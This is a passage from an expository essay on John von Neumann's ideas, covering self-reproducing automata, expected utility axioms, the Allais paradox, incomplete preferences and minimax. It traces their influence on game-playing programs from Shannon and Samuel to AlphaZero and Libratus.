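(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

which is self-reproduction.

Von Neumann used the machine's description of itself in two ways to avoid an infinite regress, in which a machine carrying a complete description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on. A follows the description as instructions, while B copies it without interpreting it, so φ(A + B + C) has to describe only the machinery, not itself. Cells do something similar with DNA, but von Neumann warned that genes are probably only general cues for development rather than full building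 instructions.

The scheme also allows for mutation. Let D be an extra structure that plays no part in copying. If the machine is given the description φ(A + B + C + D), its offspring also contain D. If an accident changes the part of the description that covers D, the offspring have an altered D and pass it on. If the accident changes the part for A, B or C, reproduction will probably stop.

Von Neumann developed five models to define building more precisely. The best known is a cellular automaton, a grid of identical cells that change in discrete steps. Each cell is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on the states of its immediate neighbours. In this model, a self-reproducing machine is a pattern of cells that produces a copy of itself elsewhere on the grid.

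Von Neumann held that the information in this model's organism lies in its pattern of cells, and that the rule by which cells change contains none of it. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who exchanged long letters with him in 1955, objected that the rule could not count as mere raw material. They disagreed about where an organism ends and its surroundings begin, which is also hard to settle for agents.

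### Reliable results from unreliable parts

Von Neumann also studied how a machine can give dependable answers when its parts sometimes fail, as both neurons and vacuum tubes do. His basic device was a majority vote. Suppose three copies of a circuit compute the same yes-or-no answer, and each is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when at least two copies are wrong, which has probability

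3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³

If e is 0.01, this is about 0.0003, so the vote reduces errors by a factor of more than 30. The part that counts the votes can also fail, which limits the gain from a single vote. Von Neumann's fuller design therefore carried each signal on a large bundle of lines and repeated the voting at every stage to keep errors from accumulating.

### Whether these machines have goals

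Von Neumann's machines have neither a target goal nor a maximised goal, because they don't measure an error and don't compare possible actions by a score.

The best candidate for a goal is the description φ(X), which represents a machine that doesn't exist until the process builds it. But no step in the scheme compares X with φ(X). If the constructor puts a part in the wrong place, the control carries on and releases a faulty offspring. A thermostat, by contrast, keeps checking the room's temperature against its setting of 20 degrees. Adding a sensor to inspect the offspring and a mechanism to repair it would give the machine a target goal, but von Neumann's argument doesn't need them.

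The voting circuit does compare outputs, but only those of its own copies. If two copies are wrong, they outvote a correct third, and the circuit can't detect the mistake because the standard of correctness is its designer's.

Calling the self-reproducing machine purposeful in the looser sense of the 1943 paper doesn't tell us much about it. One might still use the word because the machine's activity leads to a definite final condition, but Taylor's broken clock also meets that test.

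John Eccles, a neurophysiologist who reviewed the Hixon volume, thought the automata's purpose came from outside them. Lamm quotes his complaint that von Neumann's scheme tacitly assumes "a supervising genius" who designs the automata and puts the instructions in. Eccles was right about the first machine, but his objection is weaker for its descendants, which get their instructions from a parent machine.

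An experiment by the geneticist Lionel Penrose makes it still harder to see a goal in reproduction. In 1958 he described wooden tiles that could hook together in either of two ways. Shaking a row of separate tiles on a track did not join them. But if he first added a hooked pair, shaking made other tiles join into pairs of the same kind. Penrose admitted that the likeness to DNA was inconclusive. If this counts as reproduction, which one can doubt, then reproduction can happen without a goal or a list of instructions.

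### Causes and purposes in mechanics

Von Neumann addressed purpose directly in a lecture at Princeton in June 1954, "The Role of Mathematics in the Sciences and in Society". According to Lamm, he took his example from classical mechanics, which has two formulations. In Newton's, the forces on an object at each moment determine how its motion changes. In the principle of least action, the object follows the path for which a certain quantity, added up over the whole journey, is smallest. Von Neumann pointed out that the two formulations are mathematically equivalent, although the second sounds purposive because the path seems to depend on where it ends.

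Suppose, for example, that a thrown ball weighs 1 kilogram and lands 2 seconds after it leaves the ground, and that gravity changes its velocity by 10 metres per second every second. The unknown is its height, h, after 1 second.

Newton's method goes through the flight in order. The ball's average velocity is h in the first second and −h in the next, a change of −2h. Gravity produces a change of −10 in that time, so h = 5 metres.

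The other method compares whole paths. The action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the flight. Take simple paths that rise steadily to height h in 1 second and fall steadily in the next. The kinetic energy is h²/2 throughout, which adds up to h² over 2 seconds. The potential energy is 10 times the height, which adds up to 10h. So

action = h² − 10h

This is −24 at a height of 4 metres, −25 at 5 metres and −24 at 6 metres. The smallest value is at 5 metres, the same answer as before. If we divide the flight into shorter and shorter intervals, the same calculation gives Newton's law at every moment. (Over longer motions the true path sometimes only makes the action stationary, meaning that small changes to the path hardly affect it.)

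Describing a system in terms of purpose can therefore be scientifically respectable, without requiring a cause that comes after its effect. But the fact that a system's behaviour minimises or maximises some quantity is no evidence that the system has a goal, because a thrown ball's behaviour does this too.

Von Neumann allowed that teleology may be important in biology, and held that only mathematical reasoning can show when the difference between the two kinds of explanation is meaningful. Where they are equivalent, he considered the choice between them a matter of convenience, taste or opportunism, according to his brother Nicholas Vonneuman in *O legado filosófico de John von Neumann*, a Portuguese-language memoir of von Neumann's philosophical views.

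Von Neumann used "opportunism" as a term of approval. In *Von Neumann's Methodology of Science*, Formica quotes von Neumann's 1955 essay "Method in the Physical Sciences", which argues that science makes models and does not explain. For von Neumann, the only justification for a model is that "it is expected to work", which means above all that it predicts. He wrote that we should choose between rival theories by accepting the one with "greater formal adaptability for a correct extension", meaning the one that extends better to new cases.

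The passages Formica quotes are about theories in general, but we can apply their standard to goals. Saying that the ball aims to land at a certain spot works only until someone hits it in mid-air. It then lands somewhere else, and the principle of least action gives the new path only after we put in the new landing place. Saying that a homing torpedo aims at a ship still works after a similar disturbance, because if a wave knocks the torpedo off course, it turns back toward the ship. By von Neumann's standard, we have more reason to attribute a goal to the torpedo than to the ball.

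The standard is still fairly broad. Under it, the marble in a bowl also counts as having a goal, since "it aims for the bottom" correctly predicts where the marble will settle after almost any push.

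## Goals as numbers to be maximised

Von Neumann recommended opportunism in choosing theories, and he treated goals the same way. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, he and Morgenstern call their standpoint on utility "mainly opportunistic". To analyse games, they needed each player to have a number to maximise, and for most of the book they used money. But many economists doubted that anyone could measure satisfaction, so the first chapter includes a digression of a few pages showing how to derive a number from a person's preferences.

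It was reasonable to doubt that preferences could be measured with numbers. If Anna prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, we can give the drinks the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1, and both lists describe her preferences equally well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with the early study of heat, when people knew only that one body felt warmer than another. Scientists later used the behaviour of gases to develop a proper temperature scale.

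Von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure preferences, much as physicists had used gases to measure temperature. In their example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk must choose between a cup of coffee and a glass that a 50–50 chance device will fill with tea or milk. If she takes the coffee, we have some basis for saying that coffee is closer to tea than to milk in her estimation.

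### Building a utility by hand

We get exact numbers by varying the odds of a gamble. We assign a utility of 1 to tea, Anna's favourite drink, and 0 to milk, her least favourite. Then we ask her to choose between coffee and a gamble that yields tea with probability p and milk otherwise. She takes the gamble when p is 0.95 and the coffee when p is 0.4. At some value of p in between, she doesn't mind which she gets. If that value is 0.7, coffee has a utility of 0.7.

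We can now predict a choice that she has never faced. Two faulty drinks machines give out drinks at random:

| Machine | Tea | Coffee | Milk | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51 |
| Second | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.52 |

The first machine gives more tea and the second gives less milk, so they are hard to rank by eye. The calculation puts the second slightly ahead.

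The choice of 1 and 0 for the two ends of the scale doesn't affect which machine wins. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, the machines score 71 and 72, and the second still wins. This is like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Stretching the scale unevenly, however, can change which machine wins. If we square the utilities, the drinks stay in the same order, with coffee at 0.49, but the machines score about 0.45 and 0.39, and the first one wins.

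Averaging utilities was an old idea. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, discussed a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. It pays 2 coins if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The average payment is

2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit, yet nobody would pay a fortune to play. Bernoulli's solution was to average the logarithm of money instead. If we ignore what the player already owns, the game is then worth only 4 coins. He had chosen the logarithm because it seemed plausible that extra money matters less to the rich. With the gamble method, Anna's own preferences determine the numbers.

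### The axioms and the theorem

The method works only if Anna's preferences fit together. Suppose p, q and r are lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with their probabilities. Write p ≽ q if she finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q if she strictly prefers p, and p ~ q if she finds them equally good. The mixture αp + (1 − α)r gives her lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise. In the form now usual, there are four axioms:

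- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries. Either p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both).
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one, so αp + (1 − α)r ~ q for some α between 0 and 1.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. For any r and any α between 0 and 1, p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

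The theorem is that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

p ≽ q if and only if p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ and q₁ to qₙ are their probabilities in the two lotteries. The function is unique except for its unit and its zero point, as in the example of the drinks machines.

The 1944 edition contained axioms and the result but no proof. Von Neumann and Morgenstern meant to publish the proof in a journal but instead put it in an appendix to the 1947 edition. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), the appendix was Morgenstern's idea, though the mathematics was clearly von Neumann's.

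Mongin also points out that the appendix contains no explicit independence axiom. Other theorists isolated it over the following years. The original axioms concern abstract "utilities" instead of lotteries, and equally good events share a single utility. Anyone who mixes utilities therefore already assumes independence, which permits swapping an event inside a gamble for an equally good one.

The swap is the main step in the proof. In outline, with B for the best outcome and W for the worst:

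1. By continuity, each outcome x is exactly as good as some gamble between B and W. Call the chance of B in that gamble u(x).
2. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a lottery by its equivalent gamble without making the lottery better or worse.
3. The lottery now contains only B and W. Multiplying out the probabilities gives the total chance of B, which is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).
4. By independence again, a higher chance of B is always better. Transitivity carries this ranking back to the original lotteries.

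When the scale runs from 0 to 1, an expected utility can therefore be read as a probability. To Anna, the second drinks machine is as good as a 52% chance of tea and a 48% chance of milk.

Independence also explains why the formula only multiplies each utility by its probability and adds the results. She values coffee the same as a 70% chance of tea, whatever else is in the gamble. If that figure rose to 80% when milk was likely, coffee's contribution would depend on the probability of milk as well as its own, and no fixed list of utilities could reproduce her choices.

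### How little the numbers mean

The theorem does not require Anna to calculate anything. The utilities summarise preferences she already has. Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that ordinary people act in "considerable haziness" and do not measure their utilities exactly.

They also worried that they had proved too much. People may enjoy or dislike the act of gambling itself, and expected utility seems not to allow for this. They thought the axiom behind step 3 came closest to excluding it, because it makes a two-stage gamble equivalent to a single draw with the same overall chances. Someone who enjoys suspense might well pay extra for the second stage. They considered the axiom plausible unless economists adopted a much more refined psychology, but admitted that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

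The numbers don't measure welfare either. Suppose Anna's brother Ben has the same utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. Milk ruins his day, while Anna barely minds it, but both score it 0 because we chose to run each scale from 0 to 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed more than once that they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different people. Even for one person, 0.7 may reflect a dislike of risk as much as a liking for coffee.

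The axioms do not favour any particular aim either. Preferring milk to tea is as consistent as preferring tea to milk. The axioms also allow a target, such as the thermostat's 20 degrees, to be rewritten as a score. If reaching the target has a utility of 1 and missing it has 0, an action's expected utility is its probability of success, so the agent prefers a 99.9% chance to a 99% chance.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers a single choice among lotteries and does not specify how to add up results over time, a further restriction that matters for any agent that acts repeatedly. To avoid the problem of preferences between different periods, they suggested placing all events at one standard moment, preferably in the near future.

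### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated probability as frequency in a long run of trials because they wanted an objective number from which to build utility. This suits dice, but a program that must decide whether a particular change will break some code has no such frequency to use.

In a footnote to Theory of Games and Economic Behavior (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern told readers who disliked the frequency view of probability that axioms could be set up for probability and preference together, and promised to discuss this later. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had already sketched such a theory in a 1926 essay, published posthumously in 1931. He first looked for an event that a person doesn't care about in itself and would as readily bet on as against. That event must have a probability of one half for her. Bets on it can then be used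 to measure her utilities, and her utilities can be used to measure the probabilities she gives to everything else. The book's pages on utility cite Bernoulli and the economist Vilfredo Pareto but not Ramsey, so von Neumann and Morgenstern seem to have reached the idea independently.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage worked out a full theory in which a person chooses between acts, and each act has a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. If her preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. For example, suppose Anna can choose between a bet that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays £10 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. If she switches from the rain bet to the urn bet when the number of red balls passes 60, her probability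 of rain is about 0.6.

Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Mongin warns that the two conditions are not mathematically equivalent, though theorists in the 1950s often treated them as the same. An agent that estimates its own probabilities, rather than being given them, and then maximises expected utility is closer to Savage's theory than to the 1944 book.

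### Allais's two questions

Savage presented a draft of his theory at a 1952 conference in Paris, where the French economist Maurice Allais opposed him. Allais's counterexample consists of two choices, which are easiest to compare if we imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. The prizes are in millions of francs, and 100 million was then worth about $285,000.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
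|---|---|---|---|
| First question, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First question, risky | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second question, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second question, riskier | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people take the certain 100 million in the first question and the riskier option in the second. No utility function allows both. Let 500 million have utility 1, nothing have utility 0, and 100 million have utility v. The first choice means that

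v > 0.10 + 0.89v, so v > 0.10/0.11, or about 0.909

and the second means that

0.11v < 0.10, so v < 0.909.

In each question in the table, the two options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. If we cover the last column, the two questions are identical, so anyone who accepts independence should answer them the same way.

The Big Questions' *The Noble Savage* (2010) reports inconsistent answers from over half of Allais's respondents and about a third of its author's own students. The fortunes in these questions were imaginary, however. An experiment with real prizes would cost millions, and people may choose differently if the experimenter divides every prize by a million. Still, the axiom looks false as a description of many people's stated choices, at least when one option is certain. A defender can treat expected utility as an approximation that works better away from certainty. Mongin recounts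 that from the late 1970s, theorists increasingly took the result as an empirical refutation and developed alternatives such as prospect theory, in which people give some probabilities more weight than others.

Mongin shows that Allais was writing about the "rational man", not the "real man". Allais held that very prudent people could reasonably choose this way, even if they fully understood probability. *A Million for Sure*, by Szpiro, reports that Allais explained the choice as a preference for security when certainty is within reach, and quotes his complaint that people accept the axiom because "they do not realize all the implications". Allais also proposed an experiment to define rationality, which would first identify people who are rational by some other test and then observe how they choose.

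Savage also gave the inconsistent answers when he first met the questions, but he concluded that he had made a mistake. He compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56, a story that The Big Questions reproduces. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. Then the man reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. The axiom helped Savage in the same way, by exposing an error that he was glad to correct.

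Someone who sticks to Allais's answers can reply that drawing ticket 1 is worse in the first question, because she would blame herself for having turned down a certain fortune. This is a good reason for taking the safe option. It also makes "nothing" and "nothing, after turning down a fortune" different outcomes with different utilities, so her answers no longer violate the axiom. But if we may split outcomes whenever a choice looks inconsistent, we can reconcile expected utility with any evidence. The axiom restricts behaviour only if we decide in advance which differences between outcomes count.

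Mongin notes that the argument against independence treats a two-stage gamble as the same thing as a single draw. A person who regards the two differently could keep independence and instead reject that assumption, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had already singled out.

Most people prefer a pound to a penny, and a penny to death. Continuity then requires some gamble between a pound and death that is exactly as good as the penny, but many people would refuse any such gamble. The usual defence of continuity is that these people accept a slight risk of death when they cross a road to save a few pence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued similarly that a small enough probability makes the influence of any outcome as weak as one likes. Describing the preferences of someone who still refuses takes more than one number for each outcome, with the later numbers used only to break ties.

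### Incomplete preferences

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had more doubts about the completeness axiom than about combining events with probabilities. They conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two things she prefers nor call them equal. They kept the axiom partly because their rivals, whose theories only ranked preferences, needed it too. A theory was still possible without it, they wrote, but utility would become a vector with many dimensions, which they thought more complicated and less satisfactory.

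Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a utility theory that doesn't assume people can compare every pair of options. He thought this assumption, called completeness, was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, because it was hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. Suppose a patient must choose between a treatment that offers 20 more years in moderate health and one that offers 15 years in good health. She may have no preference without finding them equally good. If she found them exactly equal, adding a month to the first treatment would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the month is added, her preferences are incomplete.

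A single utility function cannot represent a gap in someone's preferences, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. At best, it gives the higher number to whichever option she prefers, but it also ranks pairs that she does not rank. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that a set of utility functions can represent preferences with gaps, provided that the preferences satisfy the other standard axioms. One option is better than another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set and higher on at least one.

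For the patient, let one function emphasise length of life and the other health:

| Option | Length-of-life function | Health function |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, moderate health | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a month | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 15 years, good health | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| No treatment | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Both functions rank all three treatments above no treatment, so she prefers any of them to none. Both also rank the long treatment higher with the extra month than without it. But only one of them ranks the long treatment, in either version, above the short one, so she has no preference between long and short.

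The mathematics is harder to get right without completeness. In 1964, Aumann published a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, reporting that one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences, or if his continuity assumption is replaced with a stronger one.

The main defence of completeness as a norm is that people have to act anyway. The patient will leave the clinic with one treatment or with none, and an observer could take whatever she does as her preference. But she might choose the long treatment today and the short one tomorrow without changing her mind, so a single choice doesn't show that she ranks one above the other. Some theorists add that a person with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves her worse off, though this depends on how she chooses when she has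 no preference. Such an agent therefore needs a further rule for those cases, and some AI designers want to use that freedom to make an agent indifferent to being shut down.

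## Environments that contain other players

A faulty drinks machine gives out tea with fixed odds, whatever the customer expects. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used Robinson Crusoe, a common example in economics textbooks, to describe someone whose whole world behaves this way. Crusoe has certain goods and wants, and he tries to get as much satisfaction from the goods as he can. He controls everything that affects the result except a few things like the weather, which follow statistical laws, so he can average over them. He faces an ordinary maximum problem, though the calculation may be long.

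A person who trades with others has what they called "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". Suppose Rosa and Carl each run a fishing boat and sell in the same village, where the price of a crate in pounds is 12 minus the total number of crates. If Rosa brings in x crates and Carl brings in y, she earns

x(12 − x − y)

If Carl stays at home, her best catch is 6 crates, which earns £36. If he brings in 6, her best catch is 3, which earns £9. In general, her best x is (12 − y)/2, where y is Carl's catch, so she can't find it without knowing y. Carl can't find his best catch without knowing x either.

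Von Neumann and Morgenstern rejected treating other players like the weather and averaging over their past behaviour, because those players are reasoning too. Carl is reasoning about Rosa, so if she starts to bring in 6 crates because he usually brings none, he has a reason to change his habits. They added that giving Crusoe more goods to manage only lengthens his calculation, while adding another person changes the kind of problem he has.

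An artificial agent's environment includes any other players. If their policies never change, the agent can learn their habits as it would learn any other stable feature of the environment. Learning becomes difficult when the other players adapt to the agent.

### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann had solved one case of this problem, the two-player zero-sum game, long before he wrote about Crusoe. In such a game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Siegfried (2006), in *A Beautiful Math*, recounts that the French mathematician Émile Borel found best strategies for some special cases in the early 1920s but doubted that they existed in general. Von Neumann proved that they do, presenting the proof in Göttingen in December 1926 and publishing it in 1928.

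Some of these games are easy. In Siegfried's example from the Second World War, a Japanese convoy could sail north or south of New Britain, and an American general had to choose where to send his search planes. If the planes searched north, he could expect two days of bombing whichever route the convoy took. If they searched south, he could expect one day against a northern convoy and three against a southern one. The northern route was never worse for the convoy, so the general could predict that the convoy would take it and search north. Neither side could gain by changing its choice alone.

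Other games have no such resting point. In one example, Rosa and Carl each choose a card in secret. The table gives the amount Carl pays Rosa, and a negative amount means she pays him.

| | Carl plays left | Carl plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa plays top | 3 | −1 |
| Rosa plays bottom | −2 | 1 |

If Carl expects Rosa to play top, he plays right. If she foresees that, she plays bottom. But then he should play left, which makes top her better choice again, and the reasoning repeats. If she has to commit to one card, the best she can guarantee is to lose no more than 1, while the best he can guarantee is to pay no more than 1.

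Von Neumann's solution was to let the players choose at random, with probabilities that they pick in advance. If Rosa plays top with probability p, her average winnings are

- 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 when Carl plays left
- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p when Carl plays right

Raising p increases Rosa's average winnings against left and reduces them against right, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 3/7. She then wins 1/7 on average whatever Carl does. By the same method, Carl should play left with probability 2/7, which limits his average payment to 1/7 whatever Rosa does. The amount she can guarantee herself and the most he can be made to pay, which previously differed by 2, are now equal.

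The theorem states that this always happens when each player has a finite number of choices. Let a_ij be the payment when Rosa makes choice i and Carl makes choice j, and let p and q be their lists of probabilities. Then

max over p of (min over q of Σ p_i q_j a_ij) = min over q of (max over p of Σ p_i q_j a_ij)

The common number is called the value of the game. Rosa can announce her probabilities without losing anything, as long as she keeps each draw secret. The proof works with averages, so a ranking of the outcomes would not be enough.

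Minimax guarantees Rosa a minimum average payoff, but it isn't always her best strategy. If Carl always plays left, she could win 3 every time by playing top, but with her minimax probabilities she still wins only 1/7 on average.

Mixing also explains bluffing. In *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, Shubik recalls a magazine article's point that even emotionless players would sometimes bluff. Harold Kuhn, one of his Princeton contemporaries, analysed a three-card poker game in which each player stakes a chip, receives one card and can bet one more chip. If the first player passes, a second player with the lowest card should bluff by betting a third of the time.

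### Chess and an estimate of who is winning

Jacob Viner, an economist at Princeton, was unimpressed by game theory. According to Shubik, his favourite remark was that if it couldn't even solve chess, it could hardly be of use in economic life, which is much more complicated. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was by then working on how a machine could play chess well without solving it.

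Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, began with a result he credited to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Chess has no chance moves and both players can see the whole position, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with correct play. In principle, a machine could find out which by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. But with about 30 legal moves per turn and games of 40 moves a side, there are about 10^120 lines, and a machine that checked a million every second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move.

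Shannon therefore stopped the search after a few moves and estimated who was ahead. His evaluation function gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each of several pawn weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The value of a position is White's total minus Black's. The king counts for 200, more than everything else together, so the program will sacrifice any other material for checkmate. The evaluation function turns the target goal of checkmate into a number to maximise.

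The program chooses a move in this way:

1. It lists White's legal moves, and Black's legal replies to each. Together these form the first levels of a game tree.
2. It evaluates the position after each reply.
3. It gives each White move the lowest of the values that follow it, since Black will choose the reply that is worst for White.
4. It plays the move with the highest of these values.

In Shannon's example, White has three moves, and Black has three replies to each. The lowest values among the replies to each move are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. In a deeper search, the program works back up the tree, alternately taking the lowest and highest values.

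This "minimax back-up" is simpler than the 1928 theorem because chess players take turns and see each other's moves. Black doesn't have to guess White's move, so White gains nothing by mixing. (If Carl could see Rosa's card before choosing his own, mixing wouldn't help her either, and she would do best to play top and lose 1.) Shannon still suggested choosing at random among nearly equal moves, so that an opponent who had won once couldn't win again by repeating the same moves.

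The estimate can mislead if the search stops at a bad moment, such as halfway through an exchange of queens, when White is briefly a queen ahead but Black is about to recapture. Shannon proposed to evaluate only quiet positions and to focus the search on forceful moves such as checks and captures. An unselective search only three moves deep for each side needed about a billion evaluations, which would take more than 16 minutes per move even on a very optimistic estimate of a computer's speed.

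Von Neumann's influence on Shannon is well documented, down to the page number. Shannon's reference list also includes Wiener's *Cybernetics*, but nothing in the program's design depends on Wiener's kind of feedback. The program doesn't correct itself between games, and Shannon called its failure to learn from mistakes its chief weakness.

### Samuel's program and its opponent

Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM, tried to remedy this with checkers (draughts). *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his program, which used the same look-ahead and minimax back-up but adjusted its own evaluation function. That function added up 16 measures of a position, such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. The program chose the measures from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and replaced those that seemed useless.

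The program had no teacher to give it the true value of a position, so it learned from its own look-ahead. A score calculated several moves ahead is usually more reliable than one calculated directly from the board. If the program scored a position at 4 and its look-ahead a move later gave 7, the first score was probably too low, and the measures that had counted in favour of the position should have had more weight. The temporal-difference rule in later learning programs grew from comparisons like this.

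Samuel made the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after each move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that it would not stay stuck. Within a game, Alpha therefore faced an opponent with a fixed policy, much as Crusoe faces the climate, and the opponent improved only between games.

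Samuel set one part of the evaluation himself, the advantage in pieces, and the program could not change it. Without it, the program might have kept only measures unrelated to good play. Samuel's example was the number of squares on the board, which never changes, so an evaluation based on it would always agree with the look-ahead. If he had reversed the sign of the piece advantage, the program would have learned to give its pieces away as skilfully as possible.

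Samuel also ran into an old problem from cybernetics. At first, his program compared new scores with scores it had calculated using outdated weights, which made the weights oscillate. He likened this to the instability that long delays cause in a feedback loop. He fixed it by recalculating the old score after each change of weights.

Alpha won 16 and lost 12 of its first 28 games against Beta. This record is a poor measure of Alpha's strength because Beta kept inheriting Alpha's improvements. Games against people were better evidence. Some fairly good amateurs called Alpha "tricky but beatable" partway through the series, and by the end it seemed a better-than-average player. After some repairs to the learning method, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel claimed that a program could learn to outplay its author in 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

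Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* added alpha-beta pruning, which shortens the search without changing the chosen move. In Shannon's example, White can count on +1 from its first move. If the first reply to its second move leads to −7, the program can drop that move without looking at the other replies, because Black can already hold White to −7 or worse. Samuel reported that his checkers program still couldn't outplay masters.

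In his 1959 notes, Samuel credits Shannon and does not mention von Neumann. He uses the word "minimax" without a reference, as if any reader would know it, so game theory seems to have reached him mainly through Shannon.

### From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

Samuel still had to tell his program which features of a position might matter. Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, removed most of that help in the early 1990s. His program, TD-Gammon, evaluated backgammon positions with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that can develop its own features from the raw board. It started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* reports that the program played at a strong intermediate level with no built-in knowledge, and came very close to the level of the world's best human players once Tesauro added hand-made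 features to the network's input.

Backgammon uses dice, but TD-Gammon can average over rolls as Crusoe averages over the weather. The dice may have helped it learn, because they push both sides into positions that neither would have chosen. A chess program playing itself, by contrast, can repeat the same few openings. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) opens by naming Shannon's chess proposal and Samuel's checkers program as the start of this line of work.

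AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, needed no hand-made features. Its designers gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network estimates the likely result and identifies promising moves. A search guided by this output usually finds better moves than the network alone, and training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined roughly 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

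AlphaZero's search also dropped Shannon's strict back-up, in which only the highest or lowest estimate is carried up the tree. It averages the estimates below each move instead, so that one badly wrong estimate can do less damage. As the search continues, it increasingly concentrates on the best moves for each side, so the averages move toward the minimax values. In the first lines of their paper, DeepMind's researchers named von Neumann, along with Babbage, Turing and Shannon, as a pioneer of computer chess.

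These games hide nothing from the players, so the programs did not need random choice, the most original part of von Neumann's theorem. Poker does call for random choice, because players cannot see each other's cards. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. It won by approximating the minimax probabilities, so it can more plausibly be traced to the 1928 paper than the chess programs can.

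### When interests overlap

Two-player zero-sum games are unusually well suited to self-play. If a program learns a minimax policy by playing against itself, the policy's guarantee holds against any opponent, including one it has never played. This is no longer true when the players can both gain or both lose.

The fishing boats are an example of this. Minimax requires Rosa to assume the worst, which is that Carl brings in 12 crates and drives the price to zero. She would then earn nothing however much she caught, so minimax gives her no reason to prefer one catch to another. But Carl would earn nothing either, and he isn't trying to ruin her.

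John Nash, then a student at Princeton, proposed a different solution in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. For the boats, the equilibrium is 4 crates each, which earns each £16. They would earn £18 each if both held back to 3. But if Carl keeps to 3, Rosa can earn £20.25 with 4.5 crates while he drops to £13.50, so they need a way to enforce any agreement to hold back.

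One problem with Nash's solution is that many games have several equilibria. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A program that trains with copies of itself may settle on keeping left and never crash in training, then crash the first time it meets a driver who learned to keep right. The same risk arises in the games that some AI designers use to model a person and a machine assistant, because the person may not share the habits the machine formed with its copies.

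According to Shubik, von Neumann never came to like Nash's idea. When Shubik praised it on a train from New York, probably in 1952, von Neumann answered that a cooperative theory made more social sense. For games with three or more players, he cared most about coalitions. Suppose any two of three people can take £90 and divide it as they like. If Ann and Ben agree on £45 each, Cath can offer Ben £50 and keep £40. Ann can then offer Cath £45, and the offers can continue without end because some pair can always do better.

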